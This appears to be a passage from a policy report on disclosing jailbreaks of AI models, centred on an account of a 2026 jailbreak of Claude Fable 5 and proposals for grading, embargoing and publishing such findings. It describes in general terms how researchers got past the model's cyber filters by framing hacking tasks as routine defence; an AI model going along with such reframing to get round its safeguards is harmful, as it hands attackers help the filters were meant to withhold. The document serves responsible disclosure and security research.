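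Saving a jailbreak for later makes sense mainly when it is hard to replace, such as a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, and not when an attacker could find it again for about $102. If well-funded groups are holding hard-to-replace jailbreaks in reserve, the models at the top of a ranking are less secure than they appear from the attacks seen so far.

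## How one jailbreak report took Claude Fable 5 offline

A jailbreak finding can also reach a government, which has more power over a developer than customers or attackers do. In June 2026, a report by researchers at Amazon led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch. The case shows how severely a government can react to a jailbreak and how quickly a developer can respond, but it doesn't test the effects of a public ranking because the report was private.

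### From launch to shutdown

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of companies, including Amazon, access to its Mythos model, which could find unknown software flaws and exploit them largely on its own. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a successor. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to trusted partners working on cyber defence. The public got Fable 5, the same underlying model with filters meant to block its hacking skills. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved the launch.

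Amazon's researchers soon got Fable 5 to do security work that its filters should have stopped. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon gave this account of the calls. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, also based on unnamed sources, adds that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

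An unnamed Anthropic source told Axios that at about 1 p.m. on Friday the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat that it did not explain. Further calls did not resolve the matter. Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m., according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using either model without a licence. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

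### What the researchers found

Amazon did not publish its report, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, whom Anthropic asked to read it. Moussouris runs the company Luta Security, co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws, and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee.

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request for security work but complied when they presented the task as routine defence. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that the paper discussed no new flaws in real software. She concluded that Fable 5 had done what defenders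 need from it every day.

Anthropic first called the finding narrow and the flaws minor. Its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. By then Anthropic had run the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

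These tests are good evidence that the report itself revealed nothing unusual, even though Anthropic ran them and had a great deal at stake. But officials were mainly worried that the same bypass might let an attacker use Fable 5 to find flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. The tests don't settle that, because they involved only flaws that weak models can find.

In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger Zvi proposed an experiment to settle this. It would use real, unpatched code containing an exploitable flaw that Mythos had found but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not find. One person would attack the code with Fable 5 and the bypass, and others would try with the two weaker models. If only the first person succeeded, the officials would be right. Anthropic's published comparison included no such test.

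Unnamed officials made a much larger claim in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. They said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the stronger model's full hacking abilities. Moussouris's description of the Amazon paper doesn't support this. No comparable description of the other companies' findings exists, and Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

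More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the Amazon paper, so their signatures reflect a general view of what AI models can do and are weak evidence about the paper's finding.

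### Why the government acted

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest public defence of the order. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises his account. Sacks said a trusted partner of both sides had found a way past the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from the hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed the controls after Amodei refused. Sacks added that Anthropic could hardly call a bypass trivial, since it had wanted Mythos regulated as a cyberweapon. That argument is fair if the bypass gave access to Mythos's hacking abilities, but the two sides disputed whether it did.

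A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and that the first call contained no details. The two versions may describe the same conversation. Anthropic was arguing that the finding was not serious, and officials who had just asked for an urgent fix could easily have taken that as a refusal.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a different reason in the letter to Anthropic. He feared that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had already accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House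 had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House hearing that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Digital Today reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had reviewed Amazon's findings before the order and that the administration judged the evidence sufficient. If so, officials did more than take Amazon's word. But they never made clear what about this jailbreak justified export controls, as Recorded Future's *The Shift* also points out.

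The government already distrusted Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the administration had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported the White House's account that officials first threatened export controls a couple of weeks before the June order, after learning that a foreign organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. The article also reported that a source close to Anthropic denied the company had needed a threat to revoke the access. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

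Sacks denied that the Pentagon dispute played any part. But so much else was going on that nobody can tell how much of the reaction was due to the jailbreak. If the developer had been on better terms with the administration, the same report might have led only to a phone call and a patch.

### The repair

On 26 June the government let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day with a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

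The repair took at most 22 days, even counting from the day of the launch, which is well within the usual software deadlines. The threat to Anthropic's business surely hurried the work. But the case doesn't show that a private report would have failed, because Anthropic had Amazon's finding for at most three days before the order. Anthropic also had a head start on the repair, because it had doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before launch and needed only to improve an existing filter rather than build a full set.

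Anthropic acknowledges that the new filter flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though it gave no figure for the increase. Moussouris had warned that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders. Anthropic did block the technique, so "cannot meaningfully be fixed" was too strong, but the warning about defenders was correct. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that every US developer now has a reason to block too much, to avoid being singled out next.

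The security benefit is less clear. When the filter blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, which also found the flaws from Amazon's report when Anthropic tested it. The fix therefore hardly hinders an attacker looking for flaws like those. It helps only against someone looking for flaws that Opus 4.8 can't find, and Amazon's report didn't show whether the bypass worked for those.

About two weeks later, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5. The repair doesn't explain this result, because FAR.AI also found none in the older Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's testers had found none in Fable 5 before the order.

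### Would a comparative ranking have calmed the response?

The controls applied only to Anthropic's models, and the government published no comparison with competitors. An unnamed administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of the level Mythos had set. That ranks models by what they can do, not by how well their safeguards hold. In April the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. That appears to be a broader failure than the one Amazon reported, but no export controls followed.

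A ranking would have given officials independent figures for several developers. According to Herrera and Nolan's source, Anthropic argued during the calls on 12 June that other models could do the same thing, but this did not persuade officials. Officials might have given the argument more weight if it had come from a tester with no stake in the outcome, especially one that had published its results before the dispute began.

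Even so, a ranking like today's would probably not have prevented the order. FAR.AI counts universal jailbreaks, so a narrow bypass wouldn't appear in its results. Most of the rankings measure whether an attack gets help from a model, not whether that help exceeds what the attacker could get from a weaker one. Fable 5 would have ranked near the top, but officials who saw it as a uniquely capable cyberweapon could have accepted the ranking and still insisted that its safeguards weren't good enough.

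A ranking could also lead to more such orders, because it regularly gives officials the names of models and dated evidence of their failures. Anthropic says every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. If one narrow jailbreak is enough for a recall, almost any ranked model could be recalled. The belief that only Mythos-class models are dangerous protects other developers for now, but that protection will weaken as their models catch up.

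Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. In the letter lifting the controls, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose them. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that the letter set no criteria for doing so and did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. The analysis also reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers after a government request, so the effects had already spread beyond Anthropic.

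The courts may limit this power. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. But Lawfare considered the legal framework "at least facially plausible".

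A ranking seems more likely to provoke orders than to prevent them as long as officials have no agreed way to interpret a bad result. Anthropic and its partners have since drafted a severity scale for that purpose.

### Can a competitor use a finding as a weapon?

Amazon probably wasn't trying to sabotage Anthropic, because it would lose a lot if Anthropic's best model disappeared. GeekWire reported that Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic and plans to invest up to $20 billion more. Amazon does, however, sell its own AI models. Gizmodo also noted that Anthropic had reportedly just committed to spending $200 billion on cloud services from Google, one of Amazon's main competitors, which may have caused some resentment.

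Accounts of Jassy's calls also count against sabotage. Amazon told Anthropic first, and Jassy reportedly stressed to Bessent that the hacking abilities of all the leading models were a concern, including those from other companies. Both details come from reporting that relied partly on sources close to Amazon. Politico's unnamed source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Amazon says only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. The other five companies remain unnamed, so outsiders can't check whether any of them competes with Anthropic.

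Whatever Amazon intended, a less friendly company could try to get a competitor's model taken offline the same way. None of the companies that called had to publish its evidence, declare its interests or show that its own models would pass the same test. Anthropic lost its best product for 18 days while it was preparing to go public. If officials worry only about the most capable model, this tactic works best against the leading company, which competitors most want to slow down.

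A ranking is harder to misuse in this way because the publisher runs the same attacks on every model and doesn't time the results to suit one company. The risk returns if a competitor pays for the ranking or helps choose the tests.

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could also discourage developers from being open with the government about their models. Researchers who want a flaw fixed but don't want the product withdrawn have a similar reason not to report it.

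### The Center for a New American Security's proposals

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security proposed a standing process for handling such incidents. CAISI and the NSA would meet with developers every month to assess whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. The two agencies would also receive reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce each one, test it on models from across the industry, and decide how to disclose it to the public.

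They would then judge its severity on four measures. The last column applies them to Amazon's finding, using the public accounts:

| Measure | What it asks | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | Does it work on one request, on many in a domain, or across domains? | Low, according to Anthropic |
| Depth | Does it work for one reply, a conversation, or a long task the model carries out alone? | Limited, since people did several steps by hand |
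| Unlocks | How dangerous is the help, and could an attacker get it elsewhere? | Low for the flaws tested, unknown for harder ones |
| Diffusion | How many people could obtain or repeat it? | High once the press had described it |

Finally, the government would match its response to the severity. The options for the model range from patching the jailbreak, to changing safeguards more widely, to limiting access to users with verified identities, to cutting off the public. The government could also help protect the systems that attackers would likely target. In June it went almost directly to cutting off the public, then moved back toward verified access when it let selected organizations use Mythos 5 again.

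Testing each jailbreak on several companies' models is the most useful of these ideas. It would have provided the comparison missing in June, and a company that reported a competitor's flaw would risk exposing the same flaw in its own model.

The proposals leave some difficult questions open. Hayum sets no deadline for the assessment and no rule for combining the four measures, so officials could have justified a shutdown with one high score and one unknown. The NSA would help judge severity, although it had reportedly wanted controls on Anthropic before anyone reported this jailbreak. The agencies would also authorize public disclosure, but Hayum doesn't say whether that would cover findings by independent testers. If it did, an organization like FAR.AI might need the government's permission to publish its results.

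## Deciding what to publish, when, and who hears first

Publishers can't take back a result once it is out, so Maple and colleagues treated every disclosure decision in the MLCommons benchmark as irreversible. They judged each one by the worst realistic harm it could cause, not the typical harm. Anyone who finds a new jailbreak could apply the same caution by first grading the finding, notifying every affected developer and setting an embargo, because these private steps leave later choices open. The publisher would then decide how much detail to release and whether to name the models, publish the result, and finally announce the fix.

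The publisher can release a model's score while keeping the jailbreak behind it private, permanently if necessary.

### Grade the finding

A severity grade helps the developer decide how urgently to act and the publisher decide how much secrecy the finding needs. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

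Suppose a tester finds a wording that gets a hosted model to search library software for flaws and write a program that cancels readers' overdue fines. It works on several kinds of flaw, usually on the first try. Finding the wording took three months of specialist work, and the tester has told only the developer. The table scores the finding twice, because the result depends on what other models can do:

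| Criterion | What graders assess | If weaker models can do the same | If no other model can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the help takes attackers beyond tools they already have | Zero | High |
| Breadth | How many different attack tasks the technique works on | High | High |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort turns the technique into a working attack | High | High |
| Discoverability | How easily attackers can obtain the technique | Zero | Zero |

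If weaker models can do the same, the finding is CJS-0, because grading stops when the capability gain is zero. If no other model can, graders add the four scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but not lower. They might raise it if the developer can't fix the weakness soon, if a single output is dangerous by itself, or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with other unfixed ones.

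Anthropic illustrates the changing baseline with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month would have given attackers something no other tool could. Every scanner detects it today, so the same behaviour would now be rated CJS-0.

Discoverability depends partly on the publisher. If the tester posted the library technique online, its discoverability score would go from zero to the maximum, and its overall level might rise too. A publisher should therefore grade a finding both as it is now and as it would be after publication.

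In November the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The Forum's proposal grades capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These roughly match the criteria in Anthropic's draft, except that the draft also includes discoverability. The library jailbreak would score high for scope and ease, and either zero or high for capability gain. On these three criteria alone, keeping the technique secret would not lower the jailbreak's grade.

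The most obvious objection is that developers wrote both scales. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* warns that a scale owned by the companies it grades will have the same credibility problem that arises when software vendors score their own flaws. The two groups of authors also overlap. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in its earliest announcements, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies are also planning a safety standards body without government oversight.

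Resilient Cyber would prefer an existing security organization, such as OWASP, to maintain the scale. OWASP is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws, and the article's author discloses being a founding member of that project. The founders also include representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so giving OWASP the scale would reduce developers' influence without removing it.

The CJS draft's measure of capability gain could also help developers excuse weak safeguards. If a jailbroken open-weight model already gives the same help, the developer of a hosted model can argue that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing. Every developer with a poorly safeguarded model could make this argument, and attackers could still get help from all of their models. A publisher can guard against this by also grading capability gain relative to only the tools that would remain if every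 model's safeguards worked.

A severity score also leaves out where a company uses the model. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more serious in a model that can operate a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. It also reports that CISA has stopped basing federal repair requirements on CVSS scores, after years of complaints that the scores don't reflect whether attackers are using a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. A jailbreak grade should likewise be one factor in the decision, rather than determine it automatically.

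Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale, which covers only cybersecurity, and want developers to extend the work to other catastrophic risks. They also note that developers have a reason to understate a jailbreak's severity, because admitting to a universal one damages their reputation. A publisher should therefore assign its own grade, show the developer the evidence for each criterion, and print both grades if the two sides still disagree.

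### Notify every affected developer

A jailbreak that works on one model may work on others, so the tester should try it on the other leading models before writing to anyone. It is usually better to notify every affected developer on the same day, sending each only its own results. If only the developer of the weakest model were told and it announced a fix, attackers might try the same approach on competitors that had received no warning. Notifying more developers does make a leak more likely. If each recipient had a 2% chance of leaking the jailbreak, six recipients would bring the risk to about 11%.

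The publisher also has to decide what to send developers. Maple and colleagues recommend sharing the general mechanism of a failure but not the test prompts, so that nobody can raise a score by blocking those exact prompts. FAR.AI gave the affected developers full transcripts. Examples help with repairs because engineers can train a filter on them. A publisher can meet both needs by, for instance, sending 20 working examples and keeping another 20 to test the fix.

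Some developers will ask for a non-disclosure agreement first. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would accept one that covers full prompts and harmful outputs but lets researchers describe their work in general terms after the fix or an agreed deadline. It should also let researchers inform governments and other affected developers. A publisher that signs an agreement with no end date lets the developer control every later step.

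Barton-Cooper and Gleave want relevant government bodies to hear about findings at the same time as developers. An agency could warn the organizations that attackers are likely to target, but the Fable 5 case shows that a government might also restrict the model. Any message to a government should therefore include the grade, the reasons for it, and results from comparable models. For a minor finding, the publisher could reasonably tell only the developers.

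### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

FAR.AI has contacts at many AI developers, yet Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers dispute the severity of reported problems, set their own repair schedules and don't guarantee to act on reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports all year from researchers whose identities it had checked. It would grade each report against a standard rubric that all the leading developers helped write.

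The clearinghouse would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo, and help developers share repairs. When the embargo ended, researchers could publish under their own names and receive a reward funded by participating developers. The clearinghouse would also publish statistics, including how long fixes took for each model.

FLARE-AI is an early step in this direction. Researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton, Harvard, Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon released the open-source tool in July 2026. It sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's coordination process, so a researcher without contacts at a developer can reach an experienced coordinator. Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge that the tool is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to engage.

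CERT/CC usually pressures uncooperative vendors by publishing after 45 days, which could be dangerous here because an advisory with the usual technical detail might reveal too much about a jailbreak. Reports that arrive through FLARE-AI therefore need a shorter advisory that gives the model, domain and severity but not the method.

A clearinghouse would also create new risks. Its archive of working jailbreaks would be valuable to thieves, and one break-in could expose every developer. It could limit the damage by storing prompts encrypted and offline, and by deleting those it no longer needs for testing. Funding from developers might make its staff reluctant to give severe grades, although an independent appeals panel and a fixed multi-year budget would help. Identity checks would keep out some criminals, but also some of the anonymous jailbreakers who now post on X. Publishing how long each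 model takes to fix would create another public ranking, which could also direct attackers to slow developers.

The proposal is still an improvement for a researcher who could otherwise only say nothing or post on social media. A team that runs an established ranking and has its own contacts gains less from it, mainly independent grading and another way to reach developers that don't reply.

### Set the embargo

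The right length for an embargo depends on how long the repair takes and how soon someone else is likely to find the jailbreak. If other people find it at an average rate of *λ* times a day, the chance that at least one has found it after *T* days is

1 − e^(−*λT*).

| Average time until someone else finds it | Chance within 14 days | Within 30 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 86% | 99% | Over 99% |
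| One month | 37% | 63% | 95% |
| One year | 4% | 8% | 22% |

Nobody has measured these rates for jailbreaks, but the effort needed to find one gives some indication. The UK AI Security Institute's skilled testers broke GPT-5.5 in six hours, and most attackers would need longer. But a jailbreak that a small team can find in a day probably won't stay known only to that team for 90 days.

Repair times vary even more. Fable 5's improved filter took at most 22 days, while Gleave estimates that a full set of safeguards takes about a year. A publisher can reasonably embargo results until a developer blocks one class of attack, but not until it builds a full set of safeguards.

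For a hosted model, 30 days seems a sensible starting point for withholding the jailbreak itself. Barton-Cooper and Gleave look back favourably on the older software norm of a few months, and 90 days would be reasonable when the jailbreak was hard to find and the developer can show progress. The publisher should give the end date in its first message and say that a leak, evidence of active misuse or an early fix could bring it forward.

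Developers with the weakest safeguards tend to need the most time to fix them, but jailbreaks for their models are also the easiest to rediscover. Giving these developers more time therefore protects the public less than it appears to. It also rewards them for neglecting the problem, although that matters less than the risk to users.

The publisher can release the score before any description of the technique, as FAR.AI did when it released its score after about two weeks. If a jailbreak affects several developers, the publisher should set one date for all of them, since a separate announcement by one could put the others at risk.

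### Choose how much detail to release

Most publishers withhold the exact prompt, but their practices differ a good deal beyond that. Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, studied weaknesses in four named models and divided the evidence into a public and a restricted set. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *ADVERSA*, used one AI model to attack three others over conversations of up to ten rounds. The table compares both with the MLCommons benchmark:

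| Work | Public | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Maple and colleagues | Overall grades, averages by harm and by class of attack, scoring rules, the judge's error rates | Prompts, code, the specific attacks, the judge's settings, each system's results by harm |
| Schwarz | Method, scoring rules, prompts and outputs with sensitive parts removed | Full transcripts and the details that triggered high-risk behaviour |
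| Owiredu-Ashley | Code, conversation logs, the judges' scores and reasons | Attack prompts and the descriptions of two of the five test objectives |

Owiredu-Ashley is the most open of the three, and withholding some material may achieve little. The released tools include the AI model that wrote the attacks, which the author had trained not to refuse. Someone with enough computing power could use it to produce new prompts. When deciding what to withhold, a publisher should ask whether an outsider could recreate it from what is public.

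Schwarz replaced dangerous details in the models' outputs, such as file locations and system commands, with neutral labels but kept the steps in order. This lets other researchers see how a failure developed, but it protects better against beginners than against experts, who may be able to fill in the gaps. For a weapons question, where the order of the steps may itself be useful, a publisher should remove the whole answer.

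Withholding evidence makes a result harder to check, so a publisher needs a way to let outsiders verify it. Maple and colleagues keep complete records for authorised auditors and researchers, and a member organization has reviewed how they implemented the attacks. Schwarz shares the restricted set confidentially with peer reviewers and affected developers. These arrangements work only if the publisher approves requests from critics as well as supporters.

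Schwarz also offers reviewers and affected developers a cryptographic commitment to the restricted archive. A program called a hash function turns the whole archive into a short string of characters. Changing even one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second archive that gives the same one. An auditor who later receives the archive can recompute the string and check that it matches the original, which shows that nobody has altered the evidence in the meantime.

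The publisher of a ranking could also post the string publicly on the day the results come out. A developer could then be sure that the publisher had not changed its evidence during a dispute. The publisher should add a long random number to the archive before generating the string, because otherwise someone could test guesses about a short prompt against it.

A commitment doesn't show that the transcripts are genuine or that the publisher included its failed attempts. To deal with selective reporting, the publisher can make another commitment before testing starts, covering the full list of attacks and requests. Auditors could then check that the publisher ran all of them on every model.

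### Name the models, use bands, or leave the names out

Naming the models lets other testers check a result and puts pressure on the developer. In 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, published results for five models without naming them. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites this as an example of opaque reporting that makes safety tests harder for the public to interpret.

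A publisher could instead put named models into broad bands, such as "under $1,000", "$1,000 to $14,000" and "none found". Bands suit FAR.AI's figures because the order of the models is more reliable than the dollar amounts. But they do little to hinder attackers, who could still see which models are hard to jailbreak. In the earlier cost example, avoiding those models accounted for about three quarters of an attacker's saving.

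The better reason to use bands is that they can set a goal for developers. FAR.AI launched its ranking with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which consists entirely of defences that some developers already use, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. A band that means "meets the standard" would give even developers with no hope of coming first something to aim for.

Leaving the names out is the right choice when the data can't support a comparison. Owiredu-Ashley reports that Claude Opus 4.6 was jailbroken in two of five conversations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in one each. The 95% interval for two out of five runs from about 12% to 77%, and for one out of five from about 4% to 62%. Three of the planned attacks on Gemini also never took place because the attacking model refused to write them. Owiredu-Ashley presents the paper as a pilot study, but ranking the models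 on these results would treat chance as a difference in safeguards.

MLCommons has turned this concern into a rule. Maple and colleagues say they will publish each system's results for each harm only with margins of error, a condition that a member organization suggested. Version 1.0 of the benchmark couldn't meet this condition because the judge made too many errors and gave only yes-or-no verdicts, and there were just 24 original prompts for each harm. Any margin of error would have accounted for chance in the sample but not for the judge's mistakes.

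The team also assessed each harm separately, considering the severity and scale of the worst outcome, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether the information had a lawful use. It also asked how sophisticated the likely attackers were and whether they mainly lacked information or physical materials. For weapons capable of mass harm, it expects never to publish anything more specific than an average across all systems. Child protection specialists said that results for each system on child sexual exploitation would help the organizations that respond to it, so MLCommons expects to publish those results once they are accurate enough.

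This is more cautious than the approach of FAR.AI and Gray Swan, which publish each model's results for chemical and biological weapons. The caution makes sense for MLCommons' open-weight systems, because their developers can't respond in the same way as the developers of the hosted models on FAR.AI's July list.

A publisher must also decide whether developers may refuse to appear. Under MLCommons' policy, a developer could decline only if its licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none of the eight did. Letting developers withdraw for any other reason would make the ranking useless, because those with the worst results would leave. Before publication, the team showed preliminary results and its disclosure plan to working group members and outside experts. This review can catch errors, but developers with staff in the group should not see competitors' results before the competitors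 do.

### Publish, then announce the fix

The public entry should give the model's exact version and settings, the test dates, the severity grade, the date the publisher notified the developer, and a short reply from the developer if there is one. The notification date lets readers tell a developer that had three months to act from one that had two weeks.

Models that pass need to be described as carefully as models that fail. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported on 3 August that someone had found one that got the model to help with cyberattacks. After that report, it was still accurate to say "this search found none" but not to call the model "secure."

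When a developer reports a fix, the publisher can check the claim rather than just repeat it. This takes three quick tests: the original jailbreak, the examples the publisher held back, and some harmless requests to see whether the new filter blocks too much. If the original jailbreak no longer works but the held-back examples do, the accurate description is "original prompt blocked", not "fixed". If the publisher announces a confirmed fix as prominently as the original failure, developers have a reason to cooperate and buyers learn that the warning is out of date.

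### When the developer of a hosted model answers

Suppose a tester spends about $100 to find a universal jailbreak for chemistry questions in a hosted model. The jailbreak fails on two competitors' models. The developer replies the next day, confirms the problem and asks the tester to keep it private for 90 days.

The publisher should offer the developer 30 days to fix the jailbreak, then publish the model's name, its score in each domain and the status of the fix. It should describe the class of technique only after the held-back examples stop working, and it should never release the prompt.

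The deciding factor is how easy the jailbreak is to find. Random combinations of mostly public techniques broke Grok 4.5 at a similar cost. Others could find a working combination within the 30 days, so staying silent for another 60 would protect few users. The competitors' results also show that an effective defence exists.

A publisher could reasonably grant the full 90 days if this were the only weak model among the most capable ones, since naming it would save attackers the most searching. The case for 90 days would be stronger still if the jailbreak had taken months of expert work to find. The publisher might ask for a progress report every two weeks and publish early if the developer stopped sending them.

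### When the developer doesn't answer

Suppose the same report gets only an automated reply, as Barton-Cooper's report to SpaceXAI did. After a week the publisher should try other routes, such as the developer's ordinary security team, a personal contact, or CERT/CC via FLARE-AI, but should keep the original deadline. On day 30 the publisher releases the name, the score, and the dates of its messages.

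A developer's failure to respond to a private report does not justify publishing more detail about the jailbreak. Describing the technique would immediately help attackers, and a developer that ignored the report's working examples is unlikely to learn anything from a public summary. But businesses that use the model need to know that no fix is expected, so they can add their own filters or switch to a competitor.

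The randomised experiment on spam supports publishing when a developer does not respond, because private reports alone changed nothing, while publicity led the worst offenders to improve. The experiment studied ordinary companies, but no comparable experiment on AI developers exists, and sending more private messages to a silent developer seems unlikely to work.

Some publishers would reasonably end the embargo after 14 days. If the developer isn't working on a repair, each further day leaves users exposed and gains nothing. The argument for waiting is that an outsider can't tell whether the developer is ignoring the report or quietly fixing the problem, though retesting the jailbreak on day 14 would give some indication.

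A publisher could also decide not to name the model if its customers clearly don't care about safeguards. In the earlier example, naming a software vendor raised the total cost when the vendor lost no business as a result. The publisher could instead privately warn regulators and the model's largest business customers, who may have more influence than the public. The case for withholding the name is weaker if a public record of the developer's silence would expose it to lawsuits.

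### When nobody can fix the model

Suppose the tester instead breaks a new open-weight model in two hours, and thousands of people have already downloaded it. An embargo can't get those copies fixed. The developer and other companies that run the model for customers can still protect their hosted services by adding filters, which they need a week or two to do.

The publisher should notify the developer and the main hosting companies, wait up to 14 days, and then publish the model's name and overall result. It should keep the technique private permanently, because a published technique will work on downloaded copies of the model for as long as people use them. On Anthropic's scale, the lack of a near-term fix is also a reason to raise the grade.

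This decision depends on FAR.AI's experience of breaking every leading open-weight model it has tested within a few hours. Attackers can already assume that a new one is weak, so naming it helps them very little, but a buyer may not know that the safeguards are so easy to remove. If an open-weight model resisted testers for months, news of the first successful jailbreak would be much more useful to attackers, and the publisher should reconsider.

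Deciding whether to publish results by domain is harder. DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed almost completely in every domain, so a breakdown didn't help attackers choose where to aim. But if a model failed badly in chemistry and resisted attacks in biology, publishing a breakdown would permanently expose the weakness. In that case, it is safer to do as MLCommons does for weapons and publish only averages across systems. A publisher could still reasonably release the breakdown if governments or hosting companies needed it quickly and the publisher had no private way to reach them all.

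The developer of an open-weight model can fully fix a problem only before releasing the weights. A publisher that tests these models should therefore offer to test them before release and report the results privately to the developer. It should keep the right to publish its results if the developer releases the model without fixing the problem.

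## Keeping a ranking accurate and measuring its effect

An entry in a live ranking describes a model on the day it was tested, but people keep reading it for months. The entry can become wrong in that time even if the publisher made no mistake.

### When the model changes but its name doesn't

The name of a hosted model refers to a whole service, which includes the trained model, its system prompt, filters, settings and the software that runs them. The developer can change any of these without changing the name. An old entry may therefore make the service look easier to jailbreak than it is, because the developer has quietly fixed the model, or harder, because the developer has loosened a filter that annoyed honest customers.

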